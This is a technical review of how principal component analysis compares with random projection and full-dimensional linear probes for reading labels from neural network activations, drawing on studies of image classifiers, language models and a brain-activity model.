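Dasgupta shows that PCA can fail badly. He generated five Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions with c = 0.5. Each cluster was elongated, with a standard deviation 1,000 times larger in its widest direction than in its narrowest. When he projected the data to ten dimensions, random projection preserved the separation, but PCA practically merged the five clusters into one because it chose directions in which individual clusters were wide rather than directions in which they differed. The same mechanism is at work in case C. He also notes that PCA can do much better than random projection on other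 data if it keeps enough dimensions, and that random projection degrades gradually as the number of dimensions falls, whereas PCA can fail abruptly.

On real classification problems, PCA has mostly done better. Paul and colleagues trained linear support vector machines to distinguish two topics in each of 295 collections of web pages. Each collection had 150 to 280 documents and 10,000 to 40,000 word features. The table gives the average error on held-out documents. The parameter C is inversely related to $\lambda$, so C = 1 is the stronger penalty.

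| Input to the classifier (Paul and colleagues) | Error at C = 500 | Error at C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All word features | 17.35% | 17.21% |
| All principal components | 17.35% | 17.21% |
| 64 principal components | 17.35% | 15.72% |
| 32 principal components | 15.02% | 13.33% |
| 512 random dimensions | 21.36% | – |
| 128 random dimensions | 24.59% | – |

Using all the principal components gives the same error as using all the features, because PCA without truncation only rotates the data and a rotation leaves the penalty unchanged. With 32 components, the classifier has a lower error than the full classifier, which could not happen with unlimited data. With so few documents and so many features, the full classifier can easily overfit.

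A collection of at most 280 documents has a rank of at most 280, so 512 random dimensions almost surely preserve every linear distinction among its documents. Some linear classifier on the projected data could therefore reproduce the full classifier's output on every one of them. The error with 512 random dimensions is nonetheless four points higher. The projection must have changed which boundary training produced, for example by distorting the margins, so the gap does not measure lost information.

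Lartigue and Mukherjee describe similar results in their literature review. They report that Fradkin and Madigan (2003) and Deegalla and Boström (2006) both compared the projections on real datasets and found PCA better and random projection faster. Speed was important in much of this work, and Paul and colleagues recommend random projection partly because it is fast. Speed matters less for a reader ladder, where the random projection serves as a control that ignores the structure of the activations.

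Lartigue and Mukherjee studied classes with the same means but different covariances. A linear reader is useless there because both classes have the same average along every direction, but a classifier that models the covariances can succeed. Across more than 100,000 settings of the class covariances, PCA preserved the difference better than random projection did, and it often did nearly as well as projections chosen using the labels. They also prove that without assumptions about the covariances, there is no useful limit on how badly PCA can do.

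PCA's good record on real data suggests that the labels people choose to predict tend to follow directions of high variance, as in cases A and B. This is an empirical regularity, so it may not hold for a given label in a given network. Researchers can check by measuring the variance of the activations along the signal.

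## Image features with corrupted labels: when fewer dimensions read better

In the constructed example, the readers had exact statistics, and no PCA reader could beat the full-dimensional one. Real readers learn from a limited number of labels, some of them wrong, and a reader with fewer dimensions can then score much higher. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, report a case where a PCA reader with about 60 components scored 36 points higher than a reader with all 1,280 dimensions of the same activations. The full-dimensional reader didn't lack information, since it can reproduce any PCA reader, and a better choice of weight penalty was enough to fix the problem.

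Wang and Zhang used three image classifiers already trained to classify ImageNet photographs: ResNet-18, VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0. They removed each network's final classifier and kept the activations just before it, which have 512 dimensions in ResNet-18 and VGG-16 and 1,280 in EfficientNet-B0. The readers used these activations to sort small pictures from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each reader was trained on 5,000 pictures and tested on all 10,000 test pictures.

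Wang and Zhang replaced 0, 20 or 40% of the training labels with a wrong class chosen at random and left the test labels unchanged. The networks stayed frozen and PCA ignores labels, so the wrong labels could affect only the reader. Even at 40% corruption, the right label is still by far the most common one for each kind of picture. For example, 60% of the cats are still labeled "cat", and each of the nine wrong classes gets about 4.4% of them. An ideal reader with unlimited data would therefore still learn the right answers, but the corruption does harm here because the training set is finite.

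For each network, they swept k from 2 up to the full dimension and fitted two logistic regressions at each k, one on the leading k principal components and one on a random orthogonal projection to k dimensions. The projection's directions are perpendicular and of unit length, like principal components, which avoids the penalty mismatch of an ordinary Gaussian projection. They repeated this with three random seeds, each with its own 5,000 pictures and its own wrong labels.

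### Results with the default penalty

All the readers in the first comparison used the scikit-learn default penalty setting, C = 1. In the log loss given earlier, $\lambda=1/(2Cn)$, so with 5,000 examples the penalty strength was only 0.0001.

| Network (Wang and Zhang) | Wrong labels | All dimensions, % | Best PCA reader, % | Components | Gain from PCA | Gain from random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
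| ResNet-18 | 0% | 82.6 | 82.6 | 512 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 73.6 | 79.0 | about 60 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 64.0 | 76.7 | about 40 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 80.7 | 80.7 | about 400 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 70.6 | 76.6 | about 100 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 60.4 | 73.2 | about 60 | 12.8 | 6.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0% | 88.8 | 88.8 | 1,280 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 68.3 | 86.1 | about 60 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
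| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 49.0 | 85.0 | about 60 | 36.0 | 27.0 |

The full-dimensional reader does as well as any other when the labels are clean, but falls behind when some are wrong. EfficientNet-B0, which has the most dimensions, is affected most. At 40% corruption, its full-dimensional reader drops from 88.8% to 49.0%, while its best PCA reader loses less than four points.

Wang and Zhang chose the best k for each seed by test accuracy, with the full dimension among the candidates, so the gain from PCA could hardly be negative. Such selection can produce a gain of a tenth of a point, as it may have for ResNet-18 with clean labels, but not one of 36 points. When they chose k on separate validation images instead, PCA still reached 84.1% on EfficientNet-B0 features at 40% corruption, against 50.2% for the default full-dimensional reader.

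The random projections are the more informative control here because they give 27.0 points of PCA's 36.0-point gain. Across the six noisy settings, they account for about 40 to 75% of PCA's gain, so much of the improvement comes from having fewer dimensions, whichever ones they are. Only the nine-point difference between PCA and random projection bears on whether the network stores its knowledge of the classes in 60 special directions. Someone who saw only the full-dimensional and PCA scores might conclude that it does.

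### Lost signal against fitted noise

Wang and Zhang explain the results with the usual trade-off between bias and variance. They split the expected test error of a reader with k components, trained with a fraction $\eta$ of wrong labels, into two parts:

$$\mathcal E(k)=\mathcal B(k)+\mathcal V(k,\eta).$$

The first part, $\mathcal B$, is the error from losing the signal in the discarded components, and it shrinks as k grows. The second part, $\mathcal V$, is the error from fitting wrong labels, and it grows with both k and $\eta$. Dropping components helps when it reduces $\mathcal V$ by more than it raises $\mathcal B$.

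To see how much signal PCA discards, they measured how far apart the class averages lie along each component. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation of class c, measured from the overall mean, and $v_j$ is the j-th principal direction, the between-class signal along it is

$$s_j=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^K(\mu_c\cdot v_j)^2,$$

where K is the number of classes. The first 40 components hold between 98.5 and 98.9% of the total in the three networks, and the first 9 to 11 already hold 90%. The activations themselves are much more spread out. Sixty components cover only 59% of the variance in EfficientNet-B0, and it takes 443 to reach 90%. Ten class averages can differ along at most nine directions, so the signal had to be low-dimensional, but nothing forced those directions to line up with the leading components. In these networks they do, as in cases A and B of the constructed example.

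However, the measure uses raw distances and ignores how much the activations vary within a class. Suppose one set of activations contained the signal directions of both case A and case C. Either direction alone would separate the classes by four standard deviations, but the squared distances between the means are 1,600 and 0.16, so case C's direction would contribute 0.01% of the total. A 98.5% share in the first 40 components therefore doesn't rule out useful signal in the rest. With clean labels, the best scores came at or near the full dimension, so the later components did no net harm there and may have helped a little.

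Wang and Zhang also write down a condition for when dropping components should pay off,

$$a\sum_{j>k}s_j<b\,\eta\,(D-k),$$

with unspecified positive constants a and b. They call it an interpretive criterion, and it can't predict the best k without values for those constants. It does at least point the right way. The right-hand side grows with the noise and with the number of discarded dimensions, and the gains were largest for the noisiest labels and the longest activations. The overfitting is visible in ResNet-18 as well: at 40% corruption, the gap between training and test accuracy was 21.7 points with all 512 dimensions and 4.1 points with 40.

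### Tuning the penalty reverses the result

In a second comparison, Wang and Zhang fitted the readers on 4,000 pictures with corrupted labels and kept 1,000 with clean labels for validation. They used the validation pictures to choose k and, for the tuned readers, the penalty as well, trying C from 0.001 (a strong penalty) to 100 (a very weak one).

| Network (Wang and Zhang) | Wrong labels | Full, default penalty | PCA, default penalty | PCA, tuned penalty | Full, tuned penalty |
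|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 72.2% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 61.4% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 69.1% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 58.2% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 69.9% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 87.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 50.2% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

The tuned full-dimensional reader has the highest average in all six rows, beating the tuned PCA reader by 0.6 to 2.7 points. For EfficientNet-B0 at 40% corruption, the gap (full minus PCA) is −33.9 points with the default penalty and +0.6 with tuned penalties. Both comparisons used the same activations and wrong labels, so the large negative gap came from poor regularisation rather than from how EfficientNet-B0 represents pictures.

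Why should a penalty work better than cutting off components? Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, give a formula that makes the difference clear. It applies to ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a class but has the same penalty on squared weights. Along a principal direction of the training data with variance b, the penalty multiplies the fitted weight by

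$$\frac{b}{b+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a direction with variance 10 keeps 91% of its weight and a direction with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. PCA instead keeps the whole weight for the first k directions and none for the rest. Both methods suppress the low-variance directions in which the default reader overfitted, but the penalised reader can still use them to some extent. Logistic regression has no formula as simple as this, but the penalty acts in much the same way.

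Clean validation labels are hard to get when 40% of the training labels are wrong. Because the errors here are random, corrupted validation labels would probably have worked too. A reader that is right on a fraction $a$ of the pictures would agree with the corrupted labels on $0.6a+0.044(1-a)$ of them, on average. This agreement rises with $a$, so a large enough validation set with corrupted labels would rank the readers in the same order as one with clean labels.

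Wang and Zhang therefore recommend ordinary penalty tuning for anyone who wants an accurate reader, and use the sweep over k to diagnose where the default reader starts to overfit.

### Where the effect weakens

On CIFAR-100, the effect was much smaller. The full-dimensional reader was still the best at 20% corruption. PCA beat it by 1.7 points at 40%, 4.3 at 60% (33.0% against 28.7%) and 4.6 at 80% (19.0% against 14.5%). One likely reason is that CIFAR-100's 100 class averages can differ along as many as 99 directions, so cutting to a few dozen components discards more signal. There are also only about 50 training pictures per class, compared with 500 in CIFAR-10.

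In their one experiment without a frozen network, Wang and Zhang fine-tuned the last block of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 images with 20% wrong labels. Readers of the resulting activations did best at high or full rank. But full rank had also worked best on the frozen activations for CIFAR-100 at 20%, so the experiment is very weak evidence about how fine-tuning affects the advantage of using fewer dimensions.

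All three networks are convolutional image classifiers, and the wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes. Human annotators' errors, however, depend on what the picture looks like. For example, people confuse cats with dogs far more often than with ships. Dropping low-variance directions might do less to remove such errors. Wang and Zhang list natural label noise and transformer networks among the things still to test.

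### How many labellings a flat boundary can fit

Extra dimensions make wrong labels easier to fit, and a counting argument by Cover (1964) shows how much easier. There are $2^n$ ways to divide n points into two classes, and *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a technical report that preceded Cover's better-known 1965 paper, works out how many of them a flat boundary can produce.

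Let q be the number of weights that training can adjust. For a boundary with an offset in D dimensions, q = D + 1. The points have to be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line in the plane. (Formally, after appending a constant 1 to each point, any q or fewer of the resulting vectors are linearly independent.) The number of separable labellings is then

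$$C(n,q)=2\sum_{i=0}^{q-1}\binom{n-1}{i}.$$

Nothing else about the positions of the points matters. The proof adds one point at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets it out briefly. Take a separable labelling of the first n points and add another point. At least one label for the new point keeps everything separable, since any separating boundary has the new point on one side or the other. Both labels work if some separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on whichever side one likes. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable weight, so this is possible for $C(n,q-1)$ of the labellings. Hence

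$$C(n+1,q)=C(n,q)+C(n,q-1).$$

A single point can have either label, so $C(1,q)=2$, and repeated use of the recursion gives the sum. Cover and Efron trace the geometry behind it to Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826.

With 4,096-dimensional activations and 1,000 labelled examples, q = 4,097, so the sum includes every binomial coefficient from $i=0$ to $i=999$. These add up to $2^{999}$, so $C=2^{1000}$, the number of possible labellings. The full-dimensional reader could therefore score 100% on the training set even if a researcher replaced all the labels with coin flips. A PCA-64 reader with the same 1,000 examples has q = 65 and can separate fewer than one labelling in $10^{198}$.

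The share of labellings that are separable drops abruptly from nearly all to nearly none around two examples per adjustable weight, which Cover called the separating capacity. For 4,096 dimensions, that is 8,194 examples, where exactly half of all labellings are separable. The share is about 98.5% at 8,000 examples and about 1.2% at 8,400.

Cover also defined a new point as ambiguous if one boundary that separates the training classes puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, because 1,001 points are few enough for any labelling to be separable. The training labels alone therefore don't determine the prediction for any such point. If the classes are separable and there is no penalty, logistic regression can always lower its log loss by making the weights larger, so the size of the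 weights depends on the penalty or on when the software stops.

A full-dimensional reader with 1,000 examples may still work. In his count, Cover treated all labellings as equally likely and set aside two things that help in practice: members of a class tend to cluster, and training methods tend to put the boundary midway between the classes.

Wang and Zhang's experiments had more examples than this, with 5,000 pictures and at most 1,280 dimensions. A random division of that many pictures into two classes would almost never be separable, although Cover's formula doesn't apply directly to ten classes. Their full-dimensional readers still overfitted badly. Having more examples than the capacity only removes the guarantee that a reader can memorise every label, and fitting some of the wrong labels can still make it much less accurate.

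### How many components to keep when labels are scarce

Njaradi and colleagues analyse the choice of k mathematically in an exactly solvable model. A researcher finds the top k principal components of $n_u$ unlabelled activations, then fits a linear regression on those components with $n_l$ separate labelled examples. The activations are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, the "spike", where the variance is $\kappa>1$. The label is a number, $y=w^\ast\cdot x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. In the basic version, the regression has no penalty. The results hold in the limit where the dimension D and both sample sizes go to infinity in fixed proportions, but simulations with D = 500 match them closely. The general theory lets the spike differ between the unlabelled and labelled data, but the formulas below assume it is the same.

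The prediction error has four sources. The first is missing signal, which either lies in discarded components or has too few labels to estimate it. The second is discarded signal that the regression attributes to the retained components because the discarded components are correlated with them. The third is variance from estimating k weights with $n_l$ examples, and the fourth is unpredictable label noise.

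The simplest case has unlimited unlabelled data and a label that depends only on the spike direction. PCA then finds the right direction exactly, nothing is missing as long as $k<n_l$, and the error becomes

$$E=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-k/n_l}.$$

Every component after the first adds variance but no signal. For D = 4,096 and 1,000 labelled examples, with $\sigma^2=1$, $\kappa=5$ and $\lVert w^\ast\rVert^2=9$, the theory gives an error of 46 for a predictor that ignores the activation.

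| Components kept | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 2.0 |
| 900 | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | 4.5 |
| 4,096 | 10.0 |

Near k = 1,000 the error has no upper limit, because the regression has just enough weights to fit every noisy label and can do so only if they take extreme values. Beyond that point many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the regression uses the one with the smallest weights. This brings the error down again, but it stays far above the error with one component.

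In the general case, the best k depends mostly on the amounts of labelled and unlabelled data. Njaradi and colleagues find three regimes for labels that depend on the spike. If both kinds of data are scarce, it is best to keep nearly all the dimensions, because PCA can't locate the spike. With $\kappa=5$ and D = 4,096, the leading component is unrelated to the true spike whenever there are fewer than $D/(\kappa-1)^2$ = 256 unlabelled activations. If unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are few, it is best to keep very few components. If labels are plentiful, the regression can estimate all the weights, so there is little reason to drop any dimensions.

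For unlimited unlabelled data, the last of these boundaries has a simple form. Let $S=\lVert w^\ast\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ be the signal-to-noise ratio and r the cosine of the angle between $w^\ast$ and the spike. Dropping the last few components makes predictions worse only if

$$n_l>D\left(1+\frac{1}{S(1-r^2)}\right).$$

With D = 4,096, S = 9 and $r^2=0.75$, that takes about 5,900 labelled examples. If noisier labels reduce S to 1, it takes about 20,500. This agrees with Wang and Zhang's results, in which the full dimension was best for clean labels and a few dozen components were best for corrupted ones. A stronger ridge penalty narrows the range of sample sizes in which dropping components helps, as one would expect from their tuned readers.

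Njaradi and colleagues then tested the predictions on Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They trained linear readers on nine language tasks and replaced up to 80% of the training labels with random labels. In the 70-million-parameter model, with PCA fitted on each task's own activations, the best number of components averaged 185 out of 512 with the original labels and 99 with 80% replaced. In the 410-million-parameter model, it fell from 321 out of 1,024 to 147. On one task the best number rose instead, which they attribute to its small training set of 634 examples. On a sentiment task with 2,000 labelled examples, later checkpoints did best with fewer components, while with all 67,349 examples accuracy was highest with little or no reduction. With only 100 examples, the best number was high again and varied a lot between runs.

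They also report that choosing k in this way always matched or beat the full activation. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because they chose k and scored the result on the same 872 validation sentences, and the full dimension was among the options. Their readers also used a small, fixed weight penalty and early stopping. In Wang and Zhang's experiments, tuning that penalty put the full-dimensional reader ahead again, and the Pythia results don't show whether it would do the same in language models.

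## How many components a reader needs: rhetorical questions, refusal and brain activity

Studies of language models often train readers on only a few dozen principal components of activations with several thousand dimensions. Whether that is enough depends on the label, the kind of reader and the scale of the activations, so a result for one combination may not hold for another.

### Sixty-four components for rhetorical questions

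A rhetorical question makes a point rather than asking for information. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested whether linear readers can distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones in two language models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, and mostly read the activation at the last token of the input. The activations have 5,120 dimensions in the Qwen model and 8,192 in the Llama model, but most of the readers used only the first 64 principal components.

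Alongside logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, they used a difference-of-means reader. It subtracts the average activation of the genuine questions from that of the rhetorical ones and uses the result as its weight vector:

$$w=\mu_+-\mu_-,\qquad \text{score}(x)=w\cdot x .$$

The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a random rhetorical question gets a higher score than a random genuine one (0.5 is chance). In the deeper layers, the difference-of-means reader reached about 0.8. The logistic reader reached 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter questions and 0.8 to 0.85 on the Reddit ones.

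To justify the cut to 64 components, Yao and colleagues also ran the difference-of-means reader on the full activations. Its AUROC changed by less than one percentage point in every model and layer they compared. They also used 64 components for the logistic and support vector readers. They state that this made no material difference, but give figures only for difference of means. They expect the discarded components to add little because the 64th component holds well under 1% of the variance and every later one holds even less.

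### What a small 64th component shows

The explanation doesn't follow from the size of the 64th component. If that component holds a share $v$ of the variance, each of the 63 before it holds at least as much, so the first 64 hold at least $64v$ and the rest hold at most $1-64v$. If $v$ is 0.1%, the rest could hold up to 93.6% of the variance. A smaller $v$ makes this limit weaker.

A real example comes from *Beyond the Trace* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reduced a reasoning model's activations to 64 components. These held 51.3% of the variance, an average of about 0.8% each, so the 64th and smallest held at most about 0.8%. It meets the same "under 1%" test, yet later components held the remaining 48.7% of the variance. Even if the later components held little variance in total, they could still reveal a lot about a label, because a low-variance direction can separate two classes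 well, as in case C of the constructed example.

The check on difference-of-means readers doesn't settle the question either, because these readers give low-variance components little weight, however well those components separate the classes. The weight on each component is the difference between the class means along it. That difference contributes to the component's variance, so when the two classes are equally common, the squared difference can't exceed four times the variance. Logistic regression, however, can give a low-variance component a large weight, as in case C.

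Suppose, as before, that the activations contain the signal directions of both case A and case C, and that the noise along them is independent. A difference-of-means reader scores 97.7% with or without the case C direction. Dropping that low-variance direction raises an ideal logistic reader's error rate tenfold, from 0.23% to 2.3%, which the difference-of-means check would not reveal.

Yao and colleagues found that the logistic and support vector readers had almost identical weight vectors within the 64 components, but that both differed from the difference-of-means vector. Their cosine with that vector was mostly below 0.7 on the Twitter questions and about 0.5 on the Reddit ones. A comparison of logistic readers on 64 components and on all dimensions, with the penalty tuned for each, would be more convincing. Tuning would matter especially for the Reddit data, which has only 384 training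 examples.

The 64 components also depend on the dataset. Yao and colleagues ran PCA separately on the two datasets, and the average cosine between corresponding components was close to zero. A reader trained on one dataset still reached an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, but it ranked the questions differently. When each reader's top-scoring 20% of questions were compared, the two lists often shared fewer than a third of their questions, when chance alone would give a fifth. In one comparison on the Reddit data, the reader trained on Reddit gave high scores to long arguments built around a question, while the one trained on Twitter gave them to short jokes and expressions of surprise. So 64 components may be enough to score well on one dataset without capturing everything that makes a question rhetorical.

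### Refusal and confabulation in small models

When a small language model lacks the answer to a factual question, it may refuse to answer, or it may confabulate, confidently giving a wrong answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether a reader can predict which will happen before the model produces its first word. In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B received 784 questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147.

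Kazei's readers rescale each of the 2,048 dimensions to unit variance, keep 16 principal components and fit a logistic regression. At the best layer, the reader distinguished refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy. Always guessing "wrong answer" would score 73.2%, and the best classifier given only information about the question scored 82.0%. Kazei repeated the analysis with 4, 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64 components, and the best accuracy for each label varied by no more than five points.

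In this model, the first two components alone were enough for 86.9% accuracy, and refusals formed a visible cluster in the last layer without the use of labels. The difference between refusing and confabulating is evidently one of the larger sources of variation there, so it's not surprising that a PCA reader can detect it.

Five points is large compared with some of the effects in the study. The refusal reader beat the question-only classifier by 7.4 points, but a reader predicting whether the answer would be correct beat it by only 2.4, so a change of a few points could double or erase that advantage. Each accuracy in the sweep is also the best of 29 layers, so a drop at one layer can be hidden if another layer is about as accurate.

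The sweep stops at 64 components because Kazei expected a logistic regression on all 2,048 dimensions to overfit massively with so few examples. Cover's count supports this concern, since 2,048 dimensions are enough to fit any labelling of 784 points in general position. But Wang and Zhang's image readers also overfitted badly until the penalty was tuned, so a full-dimensional reader with a tuned penalty might work here. Until one is tested, it is unknown whether components 65 to 2,048 would improve the prediction.

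Kazei also compared the logistic reader's direction with the difference between the class means. When projected onto the first two principal components, the difference in means keeps 96% of its length, while the logistic direction keeps only 47%. The two directions are 63° apart. This matters for Yao and colleagues' check because a component sweep with a difference-of-means reader would probably look flat from two components onwards, even though the logistic reader relies heavily on other directions.

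Components can be good enough for prediction while missing most of a direction that affects the model's behaviour. Kazei used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of directions, and found one associated with the opening words of refusals. Pushing the activation far enough along this direction made a refusal opening the most likely next word for all 30 wrongly answered questions in the test. The reader's 16 components capture little of this direction. No direction within them has a cosine above 0.37 with it, and covering half of it takes about 60 components. Yet adding the direction to the reader left its AUROC at 0.944, so the 16 components already contained what the reader needed to predict a refusal.

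### Standardising, and a few very large dimensions

Kazei standardised the activations before PCA, whereas Yao and colleagues' formula only subtracts the mean. This difference can change which components come first, because PCA gives more weight to coordinates with large numerical values.

In an example with 2,048 uncorrelated coordinates, two have a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. Without standardising, the first two components are the two large coordinates, which together hold 90.7% of the variance. The first 64 components include only 62 of the other 2,046 directions, and PCA has no basis for choosing which 62. A label that depends on those 2,046 directions would mostly be lost, even though 64 components look like more than enough by the usual measures, since they hold 91% of the variance and the 64th holds only 0.005%.

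After standardising, the first 64 components hold only 3.1% of the variance. In a real model, PCA would then pick out groups of correlated coordinates instead of single large ones. Standardising can also amplify noise, because it gives a coordinate that hardly varies the same variance as all the others.

Kazei's measurements give some evidence of how much scale matters in language models. Before choosing a word, Qwen3-1.7B normalises its last activation by dividing it by its root-mean-square size and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor. Kazei fitted the same kind of reader before and after this step. The accuracies were almost equal, at 88.9% and 89.4%, but the cosine between the two weight vectors was only 0.49. Some difference is unavoidable, because rescaling the coordinates changes the weights needed to make the same prediction. Despite the similar accuracies, the two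 directions also had different effects on the model. At the same strength, pushing along the direction found after normalisation produced a refusal opening for 92% of held-out questions, compared with 41% for the other.

Overall scale varies between models too. The average length of the activations at the layer where Kazei intervened was about 1,640 in Qwen3-1.7B, 326 in Gemma 2 2B and 39 in Llama 3.2 3B. If two sets of activations differed only in scale, by the factor of 42 between Qwen and Llama, the same $\lambda$ would penalise the same predictions about 1,800 times as heavily on the smaller activations. Standardising the activations or tuning the penalty separately for each model removes this difference. Researchers can easily check whether a few coordinates dominate the principal components by listing the coordinate variances and running the component sweep with and without standardising.

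### Reasoning states: 64 components against 64 named directions

Chen and colleagues used PCA as a control for directions they had selected in another way. They studied gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, on 120 competition mathematics problems, with up to 64 attempts per problem at each of three effort settings. They built 64 directions from the model's activations without using information about which attempts were correct. These directions were tied to families of words, such as words for caution or constraints. They averaged each attempt's readings along these directions and trained a selector to pick the attempt most likely to be correct.

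The 64 named directions could perform well just because they provide 64 useful numbers, whatever those numbers mean. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced the directions with the first 64 principal components of the same activations. They trained the selectors on one set of problems and tested them, unchanged, on three others.

| Effort setting (Chen and colleagues) | Named directions minus components, points | Confidence interval |
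|---|---|---|
| Low | −3.3 | −7.8 to +1.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −6.7 to +2.5 |
| High | −1.7 | −4.0 to +0.3 |

The components did slightly better at all three settings, but every interval for the difference includes zero, so there's no evidence that the named directions are better at picking correct attempts. The named directions are easier for people to understand. Chen and colleagues rated 51 of the 64 named directions as highly readable, against 32 of the 64 components. They attribute the components' small lead to the components being perpendicular, while the named directions overlap and are harder to estimate from.

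They also conclude that the second set of directions carries no additional information, because giving the selector both sets didn't reliably improve on either one. The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Both sets together scored 0.6 to 2.8 points above the named directions alone. The intervals for these differences also include zero, but they don't rule out a modest gain. The comparison also has no full-dimensional selector, so it can't show what the other 48.7% of the variance would have contributed.

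Another experiment in the same paper shows that a small number of unsupervised components can fail. For each token, gpt-oss-20b uses four of 32 subnetworks, called experts, and Chen and colleagues summarised each attempt by 99 numbers describing which experts it used. They compressed these numbers into eight components with non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like PCA, ignores the labels. The selector then picked a correct attempt 34.2% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at medium, slightly below the 35.3% and 66.3% for picking at random. With 16 components it reached 69.4% at medium effort but only 35.0% at low. Chen and colleagues explain that the components capture the largest variations in expert use, which need not be the ones that predict success.

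### A full curve from a model of brain activity

A sweep is easier to interpret if it continues to the full dimension. *State of Mind* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a sweep for Spectator, a model that predicts the brain activity of a person watching a film. Spectator compresses three minutes of functional MRI recordings, which measure activity through changes in blood oxygen, into a 2,048-dimensional state. It then predicts how this state will develop over the next minute, given features of the film. The reader is a ridge regression that converts the predicted state into activity in 1,000 regions of the cortex.

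The model was trained on recordings of brain activity from four people watching the first five seasons of *Friends*, and tested on other films and a later season. On the Forecast task, the reader with all 2,048 dimensions explained 16.0% of the variance in future activity. On the harder State task, the reader has to predict how a person's activity differs between two viewings of the same film. The film's features are the same both times, so they can't help, and the full reader scored only 5.5%.

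Wei and colleagues then left Spectator unchanged and refitted the reader on the first k principal components of its states, choosing the penalty again each time. Twelve components recovered about half of the full score on both tasks, and 48 recovered 80%. To reach 90%, the reader needed 96 components on Forecast and 128 on State. Dividing each gain on Forecast by the number of components added shows how quickly the returns diminish:

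| Components added | Share of the full Forecast score | Average per component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 50% | 4.2% |
| 13 to 48 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 49 to 96 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 97 to 2,048 | 10% | 0.005% |

On State, recovering 90% of the full score means explaining about 5.0% of the variance instead of 5.5%. A reader can reach 90% of its full score with few components even when that score is low, so the number of components needed doesn't measure how good the reader is.

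That number also isn't the smallest number of directions that would work, because PCA may rank many irrelevant components ahead of a useful one. For a yes-or-no label, any linear reader uses a single direction, and a sweep measures how many principal components are needed to approximate it. Wei and colleagues' reader predicts 1,000 regions at once, so it may need many directions even if PCA orders them ideally. Their roughly 100 components therefore can't be compared directly with the 16 or 64 in the language-model studies.

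The curve for random dimensions helps separate the effect of having more dimensions from the effect of choosing high-variance ones. On State, the reader scored 4.0% with 32 principal components, or 73% of the full score, and 1.5% with 32 random dimensions, or 27%. The readable information about a person's brain state is therefore concentrated in the high-variance directions. The random reader's score also supports this, because a random 32-dimensional subspace contains on average only 1.6% of the squared length of any given direction, so a signal has to be strong to be readable there, as it was in case A.

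### The number of random dimensions at which a reader succeeds

One can fix the standard for success and count how many random dimensions it takes to reach it, instead of fixing k and measuring the score. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) uses this number to measure how easily a population of neurons can be read. Its theory covers continuous variables, such as an object's position, and extends earlier work on telling categories apart.

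They divide the variable into P levels. All the activity patterns that occur at one level form a "manifold". If the level is an object's position, the manifold might contain the responses to objects of different sizes on different backgrounds, all in that position. A linear reader succeeds if its output is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the right value for every pattern:

$$|w\cdot x-y^\mu|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every pattern }x\text{ at level }\mu .$$

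The patterns are then projected onto k random dimensions. A weight vector that meets the condition usually exists only if k is large enough. The critical dimension, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest k for which the probability that one exists is at least one half. The capacity is $P/N_{\text{crit}}$, the number of levels per random dimension.

The threshold measures readability because it depends on how many different weight vectors would work. A random projection forces the reader's weights to lie in a random k-dimensional subspace. If successful weight vectors point in a wide range of directions, even a small subspace probably contains one. If only a narrow range works, the subspace has to be large. Slatton and colleagues turn this into a formula. Take all successful weight vectors and all positive multiples of them, which together form a cone $\mathcal A^+$, and draw a random vector $t$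 from a standard normal distribution. The critical dimension is approximately the average squared distance from $t$ to the cone:

$$N_{\text{crit}}\approx\mathbb E\Big[\min_{w\in\mathcal A^+}\lVert t-w\rVert^2\Big].$$

If the cone filled half of an N-dimensional space, the average would be 1/2, and one random dimension would be enough. If the cone were a single ray, the average would be N − 1/2, and the reader would need essentially every dimension.

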